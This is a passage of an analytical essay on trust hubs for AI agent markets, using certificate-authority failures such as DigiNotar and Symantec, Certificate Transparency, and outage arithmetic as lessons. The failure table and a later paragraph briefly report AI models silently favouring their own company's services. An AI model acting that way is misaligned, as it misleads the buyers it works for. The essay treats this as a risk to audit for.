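The dates for Symantec come from Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* and from eWeek. They don't isolate the effect of size. Attackers were using DigiNotar's certificates at the time, which ruled out a long transition. The two authorities removed in 2025 were treated more gently than Symantec in one respect, because their existing certificates kept working. The clearest sign that size matters is that Google and Mozilla both accepted later deadlines for Symantec than they had first proposed.

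Comodo, another large authority, remained trusted after a break-in in March 2011, although investigators found the same hacker's signature there as at DigiNotar. Mozilla said this was because Comodo reported the false certificates immediately and contained the damage. Some readers of Mozilla's announcement suspected that Comodo was too big to remove. Both explanations fit the facts. Leniency toward an authority that reports its own mistakes also makes sense, because otherwise the next one will hide them.

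Even a small authority can be hard to remove completely. Mozilla's first update deleted DigiNotar from its list, but a DigiNotar certificate could still pass if another accepted authority had vouched for it. A second update therefore made the browser explicitly reject DigiNotar, according to a security advisory from Mozilla (2011). The Dutch tax administration, taking extra precautions, kept using some DigiNotar certificates after most of the others had been revoked in November. An agent registry that expels a certifier would have to look for similar indirect routes to acceptance, such as a second certifier that relies on the first one's certifications.

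### Detecting false certificates after the fact

Certificate Transparency, which browsers adopted after the DigiNotar attack, uses public logs like the one in ANS. Before a website can use a certificate, the authority sends it to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the certificate, usually within a day. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without enough timestamps. Site owners, or services working for them, can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

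With this system in place, victims' browsers would have rejected any certificate that DigiNotar's intruder had not logged. Google could have seen a logged certificate by about 11 July, more than three weeks before the large-scale attack began.

But the logs record whatever an authority signs, without checking whether the person who requested a certificate had any right to it. A false certificate works until someone notices it, the authority revokes it and browsers receive the revocation. Google has the resources to monitor the logs constantly, but a timber supplier in Vietnam may not know they exist, so a false certificate in its name could be in the public logs for months before anyone notices.

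The timestamps also make removals easier to enforce. In 2025 Chrome used them to decide which Chunghwa and Netlock certificates were new. An authority could backdate a certificate to get around a deadline, but it couldn't change the date on which an independent log received it.

A log of ratings would have the same strengths and weaknesses. If a registry had to log every score and removal, it couldn't secretly rewrite a seller's history. But readers couldn't tell from the log whether the seller deserved its score.

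### Four ways a hub can fail

Hubs can fail through compromise, outage, wrongful exclusion or silent bias. These failures differ in how quickly anyone notices them, and protecting against one can make another worse.

| Failure | Example | What buyers notice | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise: an intruder uses the hub's authority | DigiNotar, 2011 | Often nothing until someone discovers the fraud | Public logs, a second certifier |
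| Outage: the hub stops working | Amazon's cloud service, October 2025 | The failure is obvious at once | A second hub on separate systems |
| Wrongful exclusion: the hub removes an honest seller | Customers of Chunghwa and Netlock, 2025 (a partial example) | Buyers may not notice, but the seller does | Evidence, appeals, suspension before removal |
| Silent bias: the hub favours some sellers | AI models that choose their own company's services, 2026 | Usually nothing | Outside tests, a published formula |

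The October 2025 outage began with a fault in Amazon's data-centre region in Virginia and disrupted a huge number of websites and apps that had little in common except their cloud provider. An agent registry in that region could have gone down even if its own software was working correctly.

Outages also create opportunities for fraud, depending on what buyers do when they can't reach a hub. Under ANS, a buyer that can't reach the transparency log falls back to the Silver check and records the fallback. An attacker who can block the log could therefore force buyers to use a weaker check. A seller can reduce this risk by attaching a signed receipt from the log to its description, so buyers don't have to contact the log.

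Google had strong reasons to remove Chunghwa and Netlock, so their removal is only a partial example of wrongful exclusion. But their customers had broken no rules and had to find a new certificate authority before their certificates expired. An agent registry that expelled a certifier would similarly penalise honest sellers that had relied on that certifier.

ANS partly protects agents against mistaken removals that begin with outside reports. Independent monitors watch for changes in an agent's records, but the registration authority must not act on a report from only one of them and has to verify the evidence itself. It then suspends the agent, a step it can reverse, before considering permanent revocation. Requiring more than one monitor helps only if the monitors are separate organisations. Courtney and colleagues leave the procedure for settling disputes to a later paper.

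Silent bias is the hardest failure to notice in ordinary use. The furniture company would receive a working data service and have no reason to suspect that its agent had passed over a better one. Catal and colleagues found the bias in AI models only by comparing many choices across models from different companies. An auditor could test a scoring service similarly, for example by submitting identical sellers under different names.

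### Ten hubs or one

Suppose that every buyer relies on one hub, which is out of service 1 per cent of the time. On average, 1 per cent of buyers are cut off. Now suppose that ten hubs each serve a tenth of buyers, and each is out of service 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The average is the same:

10 hubs × 1% of the time × 10% of buyers = 1%

The chance that all buyers are cut off together falls from 1 in 100 with one hub to 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion, with ten independent hubs. But small disruptions become more common, because at least one of the ten hubs is down about 9.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

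This benefit depends on the hubs failing independently. Suppose each of the ten hubs is down 1 per cent of the time, and half of that downtime comes from a cloud provider they all use. Everyone is then cut off at least 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent with a single hub. If all outages come from a fault in software that every hub uses, having ten hubs makes no difference.

| Arrangement | Average share of buyers cut off | Days a year when some buyers are cut off | Days a year when all buyers are cut off |
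|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | 1% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Ten independent hubs | 1% | 35 | Practically none |
| Ten hubs, shared cloud down 0.1% of the time | 1% | 32 | 0.4 |
| Ten hubs, shared cloud down 0.5% of the time | 1% | 20 | 1.8 |
| Ten hubs, all outages from shared software | 1% | 3.7 | 3.7 |

(The days are totals of time, so 3.7 days could be many short outages.)

DigiNotar shows that the number of hubs can be misleading. Its servers hosted at least 30 certificate authorities, including some with the names of the Dutch bar association, the justice ministry, a university and a carmaker. On a list they would have looked like separate organisations, but the same password gave access to all of them.

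A total failure can do more than ten times the harm of a failure that affects a tenth of buyers, because buyers have no other hub to turn to. If a market's only hub goes down, agents across the market may stop buying or start buying without checks at the same moment. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They warn that a crisis among AI agents could spread to the ordinary economy and that people will often be too slow to intervene.

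Buyers gain most from several hubs if they can use more than one. A buyer with access to two independent hubs is cut off 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. If both hubs use the same cloud provider, and that provider is down 0.5 per cent of the time, the buyer is cut off just over 0.5 per cent of the time, or nearly two days a year.

Dividing a directory among several owners doesn't automatically provide this backup. *NANDA Adaptive Resolver* (2025) describes a design in which different organisations can run the servers for different groups of agent names. If one group fails, the others keep working, but a buyer looking for an agent in the failed group can't find it elsewhere unless its owner has arranged a backup. If a search must pass through three servers in turn and each is down 1 per cent of the time, about 3 per cent of searches will fail.

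Having more hubs can increase the risk of compromise. Suppose each certifier has a 1 per cent chance of being hacked in a year. If buyers accept a certificate from any one of ten, an attacker needs only one successful break-in, and the chance of at least one is about 9.6 per cent. If buyers require certificates from two of the ten, the attacker needs two break-ins, and the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. So ten certifiers are safer than one only if buyers require more than one certificate. Sellers would have to pay for two certificates, which seems reasonable for a $40,000 timber order but not for a two-cent query.

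### Who oversees the hubs

Browser makers are the most effective supervisors of certificate authorities. They require authorities to follow detailed rules from the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, and to report incidents publicly. They remove authorities that persistently fail to comply. DigiNotar's official regulator, by contrast, oversaw its electronic signatures and ended the company's registration about two weeks after browsers began rejecting its website certificates.

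A reader of Mozilla's 2011 announcement objected that Mozilla was acting as "Judge, Jury and Executioner". Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. His answer is less convincing for an agent market where one registry has nearly all the sellers.

Some public law also applies. The EU's eIDAS regulation makes companies that issue certificates liable for damage they cause deliberately or through negligence, and it requires those with the highest official status to be audited at least every two years. It was written for certificates, signatures and similar services, so it probably wouldn't apply to a company that only calculates scores for agents.

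Courtney and colleagues see regulators moving towards mandatory identity for agents and cite Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. But that article is mainly about telling people when they are dealing with AI or looking at its output, and it doesn't set rules for registries that agents use to check each other. For now, the most specific duties of an ANS registry come from the technical specification, which can't be enforced with fines. One is a target of 99.9 per cent uptime, which allows about nine hours of outages a year. Courtney and colleagues hope that a standards body like the CA/Browser Forum will eventually govern the registries.

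A market can prepare for a hub's failure before such a body exists. Chrome lets administrators simulate the removal of a certificate authority to see which websites would stop working. Companies that run purchasing agents could do the same with registries and scoring services. For an hour each month, when no timber order depends on it, the furniture company might block its main registry and check whether its agent can still find a certified data seller through another one.
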